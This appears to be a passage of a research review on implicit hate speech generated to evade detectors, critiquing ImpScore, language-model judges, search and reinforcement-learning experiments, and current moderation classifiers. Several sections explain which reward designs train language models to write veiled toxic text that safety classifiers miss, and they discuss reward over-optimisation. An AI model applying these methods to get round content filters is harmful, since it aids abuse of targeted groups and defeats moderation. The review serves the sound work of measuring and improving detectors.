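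The grade therefore adds little information beyond the miss rate. With the full combined score, 89.7% of the implicit messages were hard, 8.3% easy and 2.1% medium. "Hard" also describes HateBERT's confidence in a wrong answer, so another detector would produce different grades, and a person might see the hostility at once.

### ImpScore, a learned measure of implicitness

*IMPSCORE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an automatic measure of how implicit a sentence is, defined as the gap between its literal meaning and what the speaker intends. "The soup was disgusting" should score low, while a diner's remark that he has new respect for his own cooking should score high. Ocampo and colleagues also use the name IMPSCORE, but for a word's lexicon score, which is unrelated.

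An embedding model turns the sentence into 768 numbers. Two learned matrices reduce these to two lists of 64 numbers, one meant to represent the literal meaning and the other the intended meaning. A third matrix converts the intended-meaning list so that the two lists can be compared. The score is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

The model learned from 56,290 pairs, each with an implicit sentence and an explicit version of it. Some explicit versions came from existing annotations, while GPT models wrote others. The researchers also paired each implicit sentence with an unrelated explicit one. For each pair, the training penalty is:

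max(0, 0.5 − (implicit sentence's score − explicit sentence's score))

The penalty is zero once the implicit sentence scores at least 0.5 higher. A separate penalty trains the model to give similar intended-meaning lists to sentences with the same intended meaning. No comparable penalty makes the other list represent literal meaning, so calling it the literal-meaning list is partly an interpretation.

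On held-out pairs, ImpScore gave the implicit sentence the higher score 95.2% of the time, but this figure is probably too high. About 45% of the pairs come from a dataset that Wang and colleagues attribute to the 2023 framework. They count 24,823 implicit messages in it, which is exactly ISHate's 866 implicit training messages plus the 23,957 altered copies and other artificial examples. Many of the copies differ by a single adverb. Because the researchers split the pairs at random, near-copies of the same message very likely ended up in both the training and the test data.

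A small user study gives better evidence. GPT-4 wrote four sentences on each of ten everyday topics, such as asking a roommate to move out, and the researchers and a linguist ranked them by implicitness to set a reference order. Five participants also ranked the sentences for each topic. ImpScore's Kendall's tau with the reference order was .73 on one half of the topics and .80 on the other, which means it put about 87% and 90% of sentence pairs in the right order. The participants averaged .81 and .83, so ImpScore did slightly worse than the average participant.

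Scores from different topics are harder to compare. A blunt statement that a colleague's report is inaccurate scored .94, while the most roundabout criticism of a ballet scored .83. Any fixed cut-off for "implicit" would therefore misclassify some sentences, but averages over many should be more reliable.

ImpScore's larger limit is that it doesn't measure hatefulness. The most tactful way of declining a party invitation scored 1.73, higher than most of the study's other sentences. ImpScore can help sort messages that people have already judged hateful, but it can't replace that judgment. Wang and colleagues found that three detection systems flagged fewer of ToxiGen's "hateful" statements as the implicitness score rose. If the study used ToxiGen's original labels, which come from the prompts used to generate the statements, some of the apparent misses were harmless statements that the systems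 were right not to flag.

### Language models as judges

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the HateBench study and had 16,524 machine-written texts to label. That was too many to read by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. To check its accuracy, they had it label 7,838 texts from the original study that humans had already labeled.

The judge matched the human label on 6,772 texts, or 86.4%. In 748 of its 1,066 errors it called a non-hateful text hateful, and in 270 it did the reverse. The other 48 either had no usable verdict or had a label meant for refusals. The judge wrongly flagged about 18% of the non-hateful texts and passed about 7% of the hateful ones. On 900 of the new texts, which the researchers labelled themselves, agreement was 87.6%, and the judge again called non-hateful texts hateful more often than the reverse.

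The judge's accuracy also varied by target group. On the original texts, its F1 was .959 for texts about Christians but .754 for texts about Asian people and .761 for texts about Black people. If a study used this judge to compare a detector's miss rates across groups, some of the differences would come from the judge.

A judge that labels text hateful too readily can greatly inflate a detector's measured miss rate. Suppose a program writes 400 complaints and 600 kind reviews, and a complaint detector misses 25% of the complaints and flags 10% of the kind reviews. A judge with roughly GPT-5-mini's error rates correctly labels 368 of the complaints and mislabels 108 kind reviews as complaints. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the judge's, the detector passes 92 of the 368 and about 97 of the 108. The measured miss rate is then 189 out of 476, or 40%, instead of 25%. Just over half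 of the supposed misses are kind reviews that the detector was right to pass.

Newer models show the same tendency. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about each of 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models were more inclined to see hatefulness than the median human rater. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less inclined to see it (a correlation of .52), so the problem may be shrinking.

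The wording and order of the questions also affect models' judgments. All nine models said yes especially readily when asked the general question of whether a comment was hate speech, and were generally more reluctant on specific questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Reversing the question order made several models less inclined to rate comments as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, it reduced the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by about 46%.

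Labels from a model may be enough to tell which of two detectors is better, but an accurate miss rate requires human labels. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, found that model labels differed from human ones on individual messages but produced similar rankings of detectors. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) similarly reports that a model judge can rank systems that reply to hate speech much as people do, yet disagree with them about individual replies.

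### When judge and detector are related

Even a ranking of detectors can be wrong if the judge resembles one of them. In the extreme case, where the judge and the detector are the same model, the detector flags every text the judge labels hateful, so its measured miss rate is zero no matter how much hate speech it misses.

Partial overlap has a weaker form of this effect. In the restaurant example, suppose a second detector also misses 25% of the complaints but flags all 108 kind reviews that the judge mislabeled as complaints. Its measured miss rate is then 92 out of 476, or 19%. It looks twice as good as the first detector, although it misses just as many complaints and raises more false alarms.

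Becker and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study. On the original texts, which had human labels, OpenAI's newest moderation model scored slightly below TweetHate, an open classifier, with an F1 of .838 against .844. On the new texts, which an OpenAI judge labelled, it came first on every measure. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the texts changed along with the source of the labels. Scoring the detectors against the 900 human labels would help separate the two causes.

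The risk is greater when a program steers its output to evade a detector. If the judge misses the same kinds of hateful text as the detector, it will label the most successful evasions harmless and exclude them from the count.

### Error or difference of opinion

All these tests use human labels as the standard, but people disagree too. Some think this disagreement is mostly error that better training or a majority vote can remove. This view has some support. The trained ISHate annotators agreed with each other far more than the crowdworkers in the ToxiGen study did, although they answered a different question. The annotators who passed the thank-you message would presumably have changed their minds if someone had explained the name.

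Others hold that people sincerely differ about what is hateful, and that a single correct label hides this. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' beliefs and backgrounds affect what they consider toxic. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work in which annotators labelled comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with. Training with guidelines raises agreement partly by having everyone apply the same definition, so its benefits don't refute this view. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model judges, which tend to agree with each other more than people do, could hide informative disagreement.

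Both views are probably right about some messages, but the labels alone rarely show which one applies to a given message. *ARTICLE* describes a method that uses language models to check whether each annotator's labels are consistent with one another, instead of comparing them with the majority. This should catch careless work without penalising annotators who are consistently strict, but it would miss those who never recognise a hateful movement's name, because their labels would still be consistent.

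The choice of view affects the miss rate because a researcher has to decide how many votes make a message hateful. Suppose three people read each of 100 generated reviews. All three see a complaint in 40 of them, exactly two in another 20, and only one in another 15. A complaint detector fails to flag 10 of the 40, 12 of the 20 and 12 of the 15.

| Votes needed to count as a complaint | Complaints | Missed | Miss rate | Valid yield |
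|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | 10 | 25% | 10% |
| At least two | 60 | 22 | 37% | 22% |
| At least one | 75 | 34 | 45% | 34% |

The miss rate rises because this detector does worst on the reviews people disagree about. Real detectors may well do the same with implicit hate, where both people and classifiers have to infer the hostility. Two studies could then report quite different miss rates for the same detector and messages because only one required a unanimous vote.

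## What each objective contributes

Ocampo and colleagues measured the effect of each term in the combined score by adding the terms one at a time. They began with fluency alone, which amounts to ordinary prompting with five seed examples about one group, then added the detector, the lexicon and similarity, in that order. The ISHate annotators judged the output of each version.

### Adding one term at a time

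| Terms in the score | Implicit hate | Miss rate | Valid yield | Similarity to seeds | Likely counts (missed / implicit / all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 72.7% | 80.2% | 58% | .491 | 77 / 96 / 132 |
| + detector | 53.2% | 98.6% | 52% | .450 | 74 / 75 / 141 |
| + lexicon | 62.4% | 97.7% | 61% | .449 | 86 / 88 / 141 |
| + similarity | 70.3% | 90.7% | 64% | .507 | 88 / 97 / 138 |

The miss rates and yields are again upper limits, since HateBERT may have labelled some of the missed messages explicit.

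Adding the detector term raised the share of implicit messages that HateBERT missed from four in five to nearly all. But the share of implicit hate fell by almost 20 points, and the yield also fell. The lexicon and similarity terms brought the share of implicit hate back to about 70% but lowered the miss rate somewhat. Ocampo and colleagues call the last version the most balanced, which seems fair, although its yield is only about 5 points higher than with plain prompting.

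How much of this could be chance depends on the number of messages. The paper reports 140 messages for the fluency-only version and gives no totals for the others. But no whole number out of 140 comes to 72.7%, so the true total must have been slightly different. The last column shows the counts that best fit the published percentages.

On these counts, implicit hate clearly fell after the detector term was added. The 95% range for the fall is 8 to 30 points, based on Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. The range for the final 5-point gain in yield is −6 to +17, so the full method may be no better than plain prompting at producing implicit hate that HateBERT misses. Confirming a gain of that size would take roughly 1,250 messages per version.

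The separate effects of the lexicon and similarity terms are also uncertain. Each raised the share of implicit hate by 8 or 9 points, which could be chance, though their combined increase of 17 points is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers always added the terms in the same order, so it is unclear whether the similarity term would have produced the full increase without the lexicon term.

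Even these ranges are probably too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 test items, standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals also tend to be too narrow when items are clustered, such as several questions about one passage. The generated messages are clustered too, because all those about one group come from the same small pool of seeds.

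Ocampo and colleagues repeated the comparison with their two other versions of the instruction. Again, the detector term cut implicit hate to between 52% and 54%, the full score restored it to about 70%, and the final gain in yield was 4 or 5 points. Independent samples of this size should usually differ by several points, and chance would produce such close agreement less than once in a thousand times. The researchers may have reused the same seeds, so that the search produced many of the same messages. If so, the two repeats add much less evidence than two independent experiments would.

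The published results by group don't add up to the last row of the table. They fit the expected total of 97 implicit messages, six of them about women. But the paper gives the implicit share for women as 100%. If those six were the only messages about women, there would be 121 messages in total and the overall implicit share would be 80%. The reported overall share of 70.3% requires 138 messages, 23 of them about women, and an implicit share for women of 26%.

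The larger total fits the plan of about 20 messages per group, so the 100% is probably a mistake, and the method probably worked much worse for women than for any other group. If the total were 121 messages instead, the main result would change, with a valid yield of 73% and a fairly clear gain over plain prompting.

### What the detector term removes

HateBERT already missed 80.2% of the implicit hate messages produced by plain prompting, so evading it need not have lowered the share of implicit hate much. Of every 100 messages from plain prompting, 72.7 were implicit hate, and HateBERT detected 14.4 of those. Discarding the detected ones would leave 58.3 implicit messages among 85.6, or 68%, but with the detector term the share was only 53%.

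The term probably removed more than a simple filter would because it keeps rewarding lower scores even after a message escapes detection. HateBERT always misses a message that it gives a .30 probability of implicit hate, but a version at .05 still ranks higher, and often the easiest way to lower the score is to make the message milder.

Some of the lost messages may instead have become openly abusive, which also satisfies the detector term, but the paper doesn't report how many did. Implicit hate rose after the researchers added the lexicon, which penalises words typical of open abuse, as one would expect if this shift had been fairly common.

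HateBERT caught 9 of 97 implicit messages after the researchers added the similarity term, compared with 2 of 88 before. The increase may be due to chance. All nine messages were about Jewish or Asian people, the two groups with the lowest similarity to their seeds. This counts against the natural explanation that HateBERT detects messages closer to the seeds more easily because it learned from ISHate, which also supplied the seeds.

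### Rewarding implicit toxicity directly

A search can only choose among words that the language model already proposes. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by giving each complete response a reward and making high-reward responses more likely. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) applied it to LLaMA-13B, which they had first trained to write veiled toxic replies to provocative remarks.

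Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech. Only about 30% of the trained model's implicitly toxic replies involved unfairness or discrimination, while 39% insulted the user.

The reward came mainly from a second model trained to score implicit toxicity above both open abuse and harmless replies. The researchers subtracted a multiple of a toxicity classifier's score from this preference score, along with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. To see what each score contributed, they trained one version without the classifier score and another without the preference score. Three people judged each of the replies to 311 test remarks, and five detectors then classified the replies judged toxic.

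| Training reward | Toxic replies | Miss rate, average of five detectors | Valid yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.0% | 76.7% | 41% |
| Preference only | 54.6% | 81.8% | 45% |
| Classifier only | 20.9% | 86.3% | 18% |
| Both | 58.8% | 86.6% | 51% |

Removing the preference for implicit toxicity cut the toxic share from 58.8% to 20.9% and left the miss rate almost unchanged, so the valid yield fell from 51% to 18%. (The 86.3% rests on about 65 toxic replies, so the close match is partly luck.)

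Wen and colleagues had predicted this result. They argued that existing classifiers are poor at recognising implicit toxicity, so a low classifier score mostly indicates harmless text. This is only part of the explanation. If a classifier could not detect implicit toxicity at all, it would give veiled insults and harmless replies the same low score, and training would not push the model to remove the insults.

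The classifier seems to have detected some implicit toxicity, which training then reduced. The classifier missed 64.3% of the starting model's toxic replies, so discarding every reply it flagged would have left a pool at least 43% toxic. That is about twice the 20.9% that training on its score produced. As with HateBERT, training seems to have removed hostile replies that the classifier would not have flagged.

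The model also probably learned, in part, to avoid the particular classifier used in training. Training on both parts of the reward raised that classifier's miss rate from 64.3% to 90.2%, while the average miss rate of four detectors not used in training rose from 79.8% to 85.7%. Two of those four had little room to get worse, though, because they already missed about 95% or more of the toxic replies.

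### Separate rewards for evasion and quality

*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese toxic text, split the reward differently. Its evasion reward was +1 for a response that a detector labelled safe and −1 for one labelled toxic. Its quality reward, between 0 and 1, came from a language model that judged whether a response kept its harmful intent, expressed it indirectly, read naturally and avoided obvious signs of toxicity. GPT-4o-mini served as both detector and judge during training.

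The starting model had already learned to write toxic responses from human-written posts. It was then trained further with each reward separately and with both together, and people checked how much of the output was toxic. Three other language models then classified the toxic responses.

| Training reward | Toxic responses | Miss rate, average of three detectors | Valid yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.3% | 47.9% | 25% |
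| Evasion only | 9.6% | Not reported | Under 10% |
| Quality only | 52.8% | 53.1% | 28% |
| Both | 77.5% | 59.1% | 46% |

Optimizing for detector evasion alone nearly eliminated toxic text from the model's output. Kang and colleagues report that the model tended toward abnormal, irrelevant or vague responses, which evaded the detector without conveying a readable hostile message. They give no miss rate for this version because so few valid examples remained.

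The quality reward alone left the toxic share flat but raised the miss rate by about 5 points, without any reward for avoiding a detector. In the English study, the preference for implicit toxicity also raised the average miss rate, from 76.7% to 81.8%. Adding a detector to the reward raised it by another 5 or 6 points in each study. So about half of the increase in misses came from making the text more indirect, and the rest required a detector during training.

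The English results in that comparison are uncertain because they rest on fewer than 200 toxic responses per version, so differences of 5 points could be due to chance. The Chinese results are more reliable because they rest on 718 toxic responses with the quality reward alone and 1,055 with both rewards, and the results for all three detectors changed in the same direction by similar amounts.

### Why evasion alone removes the hate

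A detector's score partly tracks real hatefulness, so optimizing for a lower score also removes the hate. Another objective has to reward hostile text over harmless text.

Restaurant reviews can illustrate this with the two rewards from the Chinese study. Suppose the aim is to write veiled complaints that a complaint detector misses, and four kinds of review receive these invented scores:

| Review | Evasion reward | Quality reward | Sum |
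|---|---|---|---|
| Kind review | +1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Open complaint | −1 | .25 | −.75 |
| Veiled complaint, caught | −1 | .75 | −.25 |
| Veiled complaint, missed | +1 | .75 | 1.75 |

Scoring only evasion gives a kind review the same score as a veiled complaint that the detector misses. Since a kind review is almost certain to pass and any particular complaint might be caught, the safe choice for the program is to stop generating complaints. Scoring only quality does not reward a missed complaint over a caught one. The missed complaint ranks clearly first only when the two scores are added.

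The drop in hostile text varies widely between experiments. In Ocampo and colleagues' experiment, adding a detector to the search reduced implicit hate from 73% to 53%. With ALICE, 40% of the output was toxic, compared with 68% with ordinary sampling. Training on evasion alone reduced toxic text from 54% to 21% in the English study and from 53% to 10% in the Chinese one.

This is probably partly because both searches combined the detector with hateful examples in the prompt and a fluency term that favoured continuing in the same manner. Training can also change the output much more than a search can, since it alters which words the model proposes.

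The effect of evasion should also depend on the detector's accuracy. HateBERT missed 80% of the implicit messages from plain prompting, so its score was a weak measure of hatefulness, and lowering it removed only some of the hate. Evading a more accurate detector would remove more, so evasion alone should work least well against the most accurate detectors. The experiments fit this pattern but don't test it, because the methods, languages and kinds of text changed along with the detectors.

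### Too much of a useful objective

Adding a second objective that rewards hostile meaning doesn't remove the problem, because that reward is also an imperfect measure. Wen and colleagues used their preference model to score the output of every version. The version trained on the classifier alone scored .42, slightly above the starting model's .35, even though the toxic share of its output was less than half as large. From this score alone, they would have concluded that the hostile meaning had survived.

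Training hard on an imperfect reward can make the output worse by the standard the reward is meant to represent, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model writes output A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true quality is .9, .6 and .4. The reward combines 60% true quality with 40% an irrelevant feature on which C scores very highly, so the reward is .62 for A, .48 for B and .64 for C.

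Among the outputs the model usually writes, this reward is a good guide, because it ranks A above B. Now suppose a program draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The averages can be calculated exactly:

| Outputs drawn | Average reward of the one kept | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .55 | .74 |
| 4 | .61 | .84 |
| 10 | .62 | .81 |
| 100 | .64 | .47 |

Up to about four draws, the program mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. After that it finds C more and more often. The reward keeps rising while the true quality falls well below where it started.

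Real training can show a similar gap between reward and true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which this gap grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. The reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, but a measure of correctness stayed near zero throughout, without even an early improvement.

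The pattern depends on what kind of error the reward makes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks outputs correctly. Other errors can make quality fall from the first step. Rewarding evasion alone may have this effect, since harmless text already evades a detector. Neither study of toxic text reports how the share of toxic outputs changed during training with that reward, so this is a guess.

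Wen and colleagues found signs of over-optimisation in their full reward. As they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward kept improving, but the miss rate of the classifier used in training peaked and then fell. Moderately increasing the weight on that classifier raised miss rates with little effect on the share of toxic output, while a large increase made much of the output harmless.

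Training also made the replies somewhat more repetitive. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from .91 in the starting model to .85 after training on the full reward. The fall is small, but variety was one reason for generating such text, and neither the toxic share nor the miss rate measures variety.

### Why the two rewards together raised toxicity

In the Chinese study, the quality objective alone left the share of toxic responses at about 53%, and the evasion objective alone cut it to under 10%. Using both raised it to 77.5%, although one might have expected a share between those two figures. The general lesson doesn't explain this result. With 1,361 test contexts, chance variation in which responses were toxic could account for only 3 or 4 points of the rise.

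The increase in the toxic share is surprising because the evasion reward doesn't directly encourage toxicity. In the restaurant example, a kind review always receives +1 for evasion, while a veiled complaint receives +1 or −1. Adding the evasion reward to the quality reward therefore favors kind reviews on average, so the share of complaints should fall. Kang and colleagues report that the two rewards complement each other, but they don't explain how evasion could have increased the toxic share.

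In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a model learns slowly from a reward that gives similar scores to all the responses the model is likely to write, however accurately the reward ranks them. In their experiments, a model improved more slowly with a reward that ranked every pair of responses correctly but barely separated their scores than with several less accurate rewards. They suggest that combining rewards can help by spreading the scores out.

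On a five-point scale, the quality reward alone raised the average human rating for indirectness from 3.47 to 3.92 and for naturalness from 3.95 to 4.18, almost as high as both rewards together (4.00 and 4.20). The model was therefore learning from the quality reward, but apparently not to be toxic more often. These ratings fit poorly with the idea that GPT-4o-mini gave most responses nearly the same quality score, which would have taught the model little, and that the evasion reward sped up training by spreading the scores.

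The training method may help to explain that. It compares several responses to the same context and divides the differences in reward by their spread. *GDPO* (2026) shows that, as a result, a pair of responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 produces exactly the same adjustment to the model as a pair with 0 and 2, although the second difference is twice as large.

With the quality reward alone, polishing an already hostile response could count as much as replacing a harmless response with a hostile one. This would make the text more indirect and natural without raising the toxic share, which is what happened. Adding evasion would increase the spread in many groups of responses, reducing the effect of minor polish. But it still wouldn't push the model toward hostile text, so this account explains why the toxic share stayed flat with quality alone better than it explains why the share rose with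 evasion.

The rise may also be partly an accident of training. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when repeated from another random starting point, and the paper appears to report only one run for each reward, whereas Razin and colleagues ran each of their versions three times. In the English study, adding the classifier to the preference reward raised the toxic share only from 54.6% to 58.8%, a difference well within chance. Repeating the Chinese runs a few times and recording the toxic share during training would show whether the jump is real and which reward drives it.

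## What current classifiers miss and why

Ocampo and colleagues ran their experiments against HateBERT, which came out in 2021. Newer detectors catch more implicit hate but still miss much of it, and those that catch the most may also flag more harmless text.

### Detectors in use in late 2026

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will switch off Perspective, the best-known toxicity detector of the past decade, on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with moving to another one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They found 223 research papers that tested or used it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

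The closure also makes older results impossible to repeat. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The toxicity rates in the DExperts comparison came from Perspective, so nobody will be able to reproduce them exactly after December. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a partial record.

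Several kinds of detector can replace Perspective. Detoxify is free and open, but it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its training data come from Jigsaw's own competitions. OpenAI's moderation service is also free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Its default name points to the latest model, so its results can also change without notice. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the operator supply the policy. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, sites losing Perspective are advised to use a general language model. In China, Tencent and Baidu sell moderation services.

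### Hostility presented as argument

*SoftHateBench* (Su et al., January 2026) tests how well detectors recognise hostility that sounds like reasonable argument. The researchers took 4,745 hateful posts from public datasets and used the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 to rewrite the hostile position in each as a sober-sounding argument.

A restaurant review could do the same thing: "Diners expect a kitchen to pass its inspections. Inspectors have visited this one three times since May." Neither sentence criticises the restaurant, but a reader will probably conclude that the kitchen is dirty and that nobody should eat there.

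Each post has three such versions. The first names the target group, the second refers to it less directly, and the third also softens the hostility. Twelve detectors then classified every text, and the table shows the share they flagged as hateful.

| Detectors | Original posts | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three encoder classifiers | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
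| Three guard models | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Four open general models | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.3% | 53.1% | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

Detectors of the same type can differ widely. On the first tier, ShieldGemma flagged 61.1% of the texts and Llama Guard 3 only 16.5%. GPT-5 mini did best on the third tier, with 49.8%.

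The original HateBERT, one of the encoders, flagged 25% of the original posts and none of the rewritten ones. It may not have been working as a classifier at all. The public version predicts missing words and needs training on labelled messages before it can detect hate, but Su and colleagues used released models without further training. The other two encoders flagged an average of 73% of the original posts, and about 25%, 17% and 10% of the posts in the three tiers.

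The researchers' selection of texts also exaggerates the fall from 76.8% to 43.5%. They kept an original post only if more than seven of 11 detectors flagged it, and at least five of those 11 were among the 12 they later tested. They then used two other classifiers to remove rewritten versions that looked hateful. This selection made the original posts easier to detect and the rewritten ones harder. Both of the filtering classifiers were encoders, so the filtering probably lowered the encoders' scores most.

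A perfect detector should not flag every rewritten text. Three annotators checked 500 texts from each tier and could infer a hostile position in 85% of the first, 76% of the second and 64% of the third. If the detectors flagged only texts in which annotators would infer hostility, they caught 51%, 43% and 33% of those texts on average. These are upper limits, since some flags probably fell on other texts. Detection still declines from tier to tier, but by about a third overall, compared with about half when all rewritten texts are counted. By the same calculation, GPT-5 mini may have caught as many as 78% of the texts with an inferable hostile position in the third tier.

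The 64% figure may be too high. The annotators also judged whether the underlying argument was coherent, so they probably knew the intended conclusion, which would make the hostility easier to see. The generated texts do seem realistic in style. When annotators tried to distinguish 155 of them from 155 real examples of such hostility from X, they were right 57.1% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

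The main results don't include false alarms, but in a smaller test Su and colleagues gave three models both hostile arguments and matching harmless ones, which favoured welcoming or protecting the same groups. They report only the accuracy and the F1 averaged over the two labels. If the two sets were the same size, these figures are enough to work out how often each model flagged each kind of text:

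| Model | Hostile texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.6% | About 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The calculated rates for hostile texts match the three models' published scores on the third tier, so the assumption of equal sets is almost certainly right. DeepSeek-V3.1 missed three quarters of the hostile texts but raised almost no false alarms. It might catch more if it were instructed to flag less cautiously. The harmless texts were also fairly easy to classify, since they openly supported the group. Neutral or critical texts that aren't hateful would be a harder test.

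### Machine-written hate

Detectors look much better in *HateBench*, which tested eight of them on 7,838 human-labelled texts from six language models. TweetHate, an encoder trained on tweets, had the highest F1 at .864. OpenAI's moderation model scored .852 and Perspective .821.

Perspective did much worse on text from GPT-4 (F1 of .621) than on text from GPT-3.5 (.878), a difference the averages don't show. Much of the drop came from false alarms. Perspective wrongly flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. About the same share of GPT-4's harmless texts (53%) contained profanity. The flagged texts and the profane ones aren't necessarily the same, but the similar shares suggest that swear words set off many of the false alarms. The researchers also point to GPT-4's more varied and less natural wording.

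Becker and colleagues repeated the study in September 2026 with newly chosen thresholds. On the original texts, six of the eight detectors came within about .02 of their earlier F1. The nine detectors in the new study still had difficulty with GPT-4's texts, scoring between .573 and .746 on them, compared with .809 to .941 on GPT-3.5's.

The detectors' F1 scores ranged from .725 to .891 on a new set of 10,953 texts. These scores are less certain because a language model labeled the texts. The set is also of little use for studying hate written by recent OpenAI models, because it includes only harmless texts from them.

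The same detectors did considerably worse on comments written by people, with F1 between .472 and .663. If hateful comments are rarer in the human dataset, precision and F1 will be lower even with the same error rates, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that machine-written hate is easier to detect. But the language models in *HateBench* were answering simple requests for something negative about a group, so much of their output was probably blunt, which would explain why the scores are so much higher than in *SoftHateBench*.

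### Newer models on ordinary posts

Detectors also miss many toxic posts that were not written or altered to test them. Before testing their own generated text, Kang and colleagues ran seven detectors on toxic posts from five public Chinese datasets. The detectors' average miss rate was between 52% and 60% on every dataset.

| Detector | Average miss rate | Range across the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
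| Baidu moderation service | 82.7% | 74.7–90.2% |
| Tencent moderation service | 80.5% | 64.3–88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.6% | 43.5–68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.8% | 46.7–61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 40.2–55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 24.3–43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.4% | 20.3–31.8% |

The average miss rate was 54% across all five datasets and 68% on text from the model trained for both evasion and quality. Most of the misses therefore didn't depend on training a generator to evade detectors, although that training raised the miss rate.

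The ranking is hard to interpret without false-alarm rates. Qwen3-8B, a small model, missed fewer posts than GPT-5.4, perhaps because it handles Chinese slang better or flags more posts overall. The two commercial services may also enforce rules that are narrower than the datasets' labels. Toxicity includes personal insults and cyberbullying, so a service that removes only serious abuse would pass many posts labelled toxic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test, which may do better.

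### Four explanations

The best-supported explanation for older detectors' errors is that they rely on surface cues, such as particular words. The encoders had the lowest scores on *SoftHateBench*, and most of them also struggled with GPT-4's harmless but profane texts. Perspective showed a similar pattern of errors. AutoMod's results also support this explanation, since it blocked messages it had previously missed once they contained a slur.

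General language models do better on reworded hostility, so word associations can't fully explain what they miss. Su and colleagues argue that the models fail because they don't work out the missing steps of the argument. To test this, the researchers added the unstated premise to each text. On the third tier, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Also adding the general rule that links the premise to the conclusion raised it only to 94.2%.

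That is a large gain, but the premise nearly states the answer. In the restaurant example, it would be "This kitchen is dirty", which any complaint detector should recognise without the rest of the review. The experiment shows that Qwen3-4B recognises hostility when it is stated. It remains unclear whether the model could not infer the premise, or inferred it but didn't classify the text as hateful. Testing the model on the premise alone would show how much the original text contributed.

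GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, flagged 48.9% of first-tier texts, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B flagged 73.5%. Su and colleagues conclude that general reasoning isn't enough. But these results don't establish that, because GPT-OSS-20B hardly ever flagged harmless texts and there is no comparable figure for Gemma, which may flag more texts of every kind.

Some messages can't be judged from their text alone. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts comments by the information a detector needs to judge them. "I've had better meals on planes" can be understood without further information. "The soup took me back to the summer of 2019" is a complaint only to someone who knows that the restaurant had a food poisoning outbreak that year. "Well, that was memorable" could be praise or sarcasm, depending on what came before it.

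The system sends each of three kinds of comment to a different method. It beat most of its rivals on four datasets, which is consistent with the three kinds needing different treatment. The comparison somewhat favours it, however, because one of its methods also trains on the test comments, without their true labels. For comments that lack context, a language model infers a possible situation. This can help with familiar kinds of sarcasm, but a plausible guess can't replace the actual conversation.

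Missing context explains less of the result on *SoftHateBench*, because the annotators recognised the hostility in most of the texts, even in the third tier, without seeing any surrounding conversation. Missing context probably matters more for real posts, such as the many implicit messages in ISHate that depend on it.

Finally, a detector may pass a text because the detector's policy allows it. Su and colleagues describe the texts in *SoftHateBench* as "policy-compliant", meaning that they break no explicit rule. The general models' instructions covered calls for exclusion or the removal of rights, but the guard models used their own policies. A guard model may therefore have interpreted an argument for stricter border controls correctly and still passed it.

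The results for different targets fit this explanation. GPT-5 mini flagged 84.7% of first-tier texts about gay and lesbian people, 64.4% about the working class and 20.0% about elites. Neither class nor elite status is on Meta's list of protected characteristics. Politics and social class were the hardest subjects overall, and Su and colleagues note that hostility in these areas often resembles legitimate debate. Some of these apparent misses are disagreements about what the rules should cover, which a better classifier wouldn't resolve.

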